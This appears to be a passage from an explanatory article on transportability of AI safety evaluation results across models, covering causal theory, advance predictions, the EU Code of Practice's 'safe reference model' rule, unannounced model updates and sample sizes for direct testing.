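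The choice of what to measure also matters. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers don't know people's ages, so they record language skills, which are related to age but do not affect the treatment. If New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the result has to be adjusted. The data on skills can look identical in both cases, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion". Using a safety benchmark as a stand-in for recognition creates the same problem, since a new model may score higher only because its developer trained it on the benchmark's questions.

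Extending the result is also harder if the prompt changes what researchers measure, for example by making the model better at recognizing harm. They would then need to know how often the new model recognizes harm with the prompt in place. To find out, they would usually have to run the prompt on that model, in which case they might as well score its answers.

The standard theory also requires that the intervention mean the same thing in both models. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists this condition along with the same variables and the same causal diagram. An identical system prompt plausibly means the same thing in both models, but a steering vector copied from one to the other may not.

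### Predictions made in advance

Researchers can test any of these arguments by using it to predict the effect in a model that hasn't been released, publishing the prediction, and then running the experiment. This is a better check than leaving out one tested model at a time, because nobody can adjust the method to fit a result that doesn't exist yet. It also tests the extrapolation researchers need to make, from older models to newer ones. An easier option is to fit the analysis to models released before a certain date and predict the effect in later ones, but the researchers may already know those results.

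A prediction has to be precise enough that a plausible result could prove it wrong. The fitted line for size predicts a fall of 10 to 40 points in a model with 512 billion parameters, so nearly any worthwhile benefit would count as a success. Testing whether the line is more accurate over several new models than a simple rival, such as always predicting the panel's average of 10 points, would be more informative.

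One success is weak evidence. As with claims about most models, researchers would need 29 successes in a row to show that a method's prediction intervals are right more than 90% of the time. Getting that many could easily take years for large commercial models.

There seems to be little evidence of this kind so far. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether transportability theory can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. Trott suggests that a sign of progress would be a classification of models that predicts which mechanisms two models share.

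### The European Union's rule for similar models

Engineers often argue that a new system is safe because it resembles an older one with a good record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool that differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years. According to the paper, such analogies weaken as the systems differ more in design or context.

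The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a rule based on this kind of argument. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

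Appendix 2 of the safety chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, such as help with cyberattacks. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
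- The developer can see enough of its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes the test in Appendix 2.2:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
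- The new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on every relevant light-weight benchmark of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

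The developer must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. It then does not have to arrange independent external evaluations of the model, give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the routine six-month updates to the report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

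The rule resembles a non-inferiority test, since both compare a new case with an accepted one and check for a difference in only one direction. But a non-inferiority test has a numerical margin, while the Code leaves "negligible", "material" and "sufficiently wide" to judgement. The lack of a margin matters a lot in practice. If two models each score 40% on a benchmark of 500 questions, the new model's true score could still be about 5 points higher, so equal scores do not establish that its capabilities are no greater.

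The rule also differs from a non-inferiority test in its burden of proof. A non-inferiority test fails when there is too little data, but the condition about known differences is easier to meet when a developer has not looked hard for them. The benchmark condition partly prevents this, but it measures capabilities, not how well safeguards work. A weaker model can pass it and still follow a safety prompt less reliably than the reference model did. Anyone using the rule to extend evidence about an intervention should therefore compare the intervention's effect in the two models directly.

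Another risk is that small declines can add up over repeated comparisons. If each new model may be 1 point worse than the last, five releases could produce a 5-point decline. The Code limits this by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full assessment, but it does not specify whether an assessment with exemptions counts.

Enforcement has changed more than the text. The Commission still publishes the July 2025 version, and signatories discussed other provisions when they met in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for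 information*. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still set many of the criteria themselves, and proposes a public classification of their choices, such as when to stop testing. A stated margin for "negligible" would fit naturally in that classification.

### Updates without a new name

Providers do not always announce updates to the models they host, so a model can come to differ from the one tested while keeping the same name. After an update, an earlier result may well still hold, but it comes from a closely related model, and nobody has tested it on the current one.

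The Code addresses this problem in part by using "model" to mean a single version when it compares models. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer can require a new report. If a deliberate change undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must finish reassessing the model before releasing the change. But the report goes to the AI Office, so outside researchers may never learn what changed. Self-driving cars raise a similar problem, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a cautious Bayesian method for reusing safety evidence after such a change.

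Researchers can at least record the exact model version and test dates, and regularly repeat a small part of the experiment. Suppose model A, given the safety prompt, answered 18% of the 230 requests in the original test harmfully. If an update raised that rate to 30%, a repeat with about 115 requests would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The researchers would also have to repeat the control arm to find out whether the prompt has stopped working or the model has become more harmful generally. Weekly checks at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year, so it makes sense to confirm an alarm with fresh requests.

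### When to test the target directly

When anyone can try a prompt through an ordinary interface, testing the new model often takes less effort than arguing from others. Even with an unlimited panel, the effect in the next model would still vary around the average with standard deviation τ. A direct test of that model is equally precise when its standard error equals τ, which in the five-model example takes about 150 requests per arm if τ is 5 points and about 930 if τ is 2. So if τ is 5, a company would learn no more about its own model from an unlimited panel than from 300 of that model's answers, and it would learn even less from the panel if its model is unlike those tested.

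Arguing from other models makes more sense when a direct test is slow, expensive or impossible. The model may not exist yet, or the intervention may require retraining it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, which is a long time to spend on every minor version. Very rare harms are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer less than once in 10,000 requests, researchers would need about 30,000 requests with no failures.

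Trott considers a related objection, that automated tools may soon examine each new model so quickly that researchers no longer need to generalize from old ones. Trott replies that a theory of generalization would still help describe how models resemble each other and how they differ. That is a good reason to keep studying generalization, but a company that can quickly test a new model directly should still do so.
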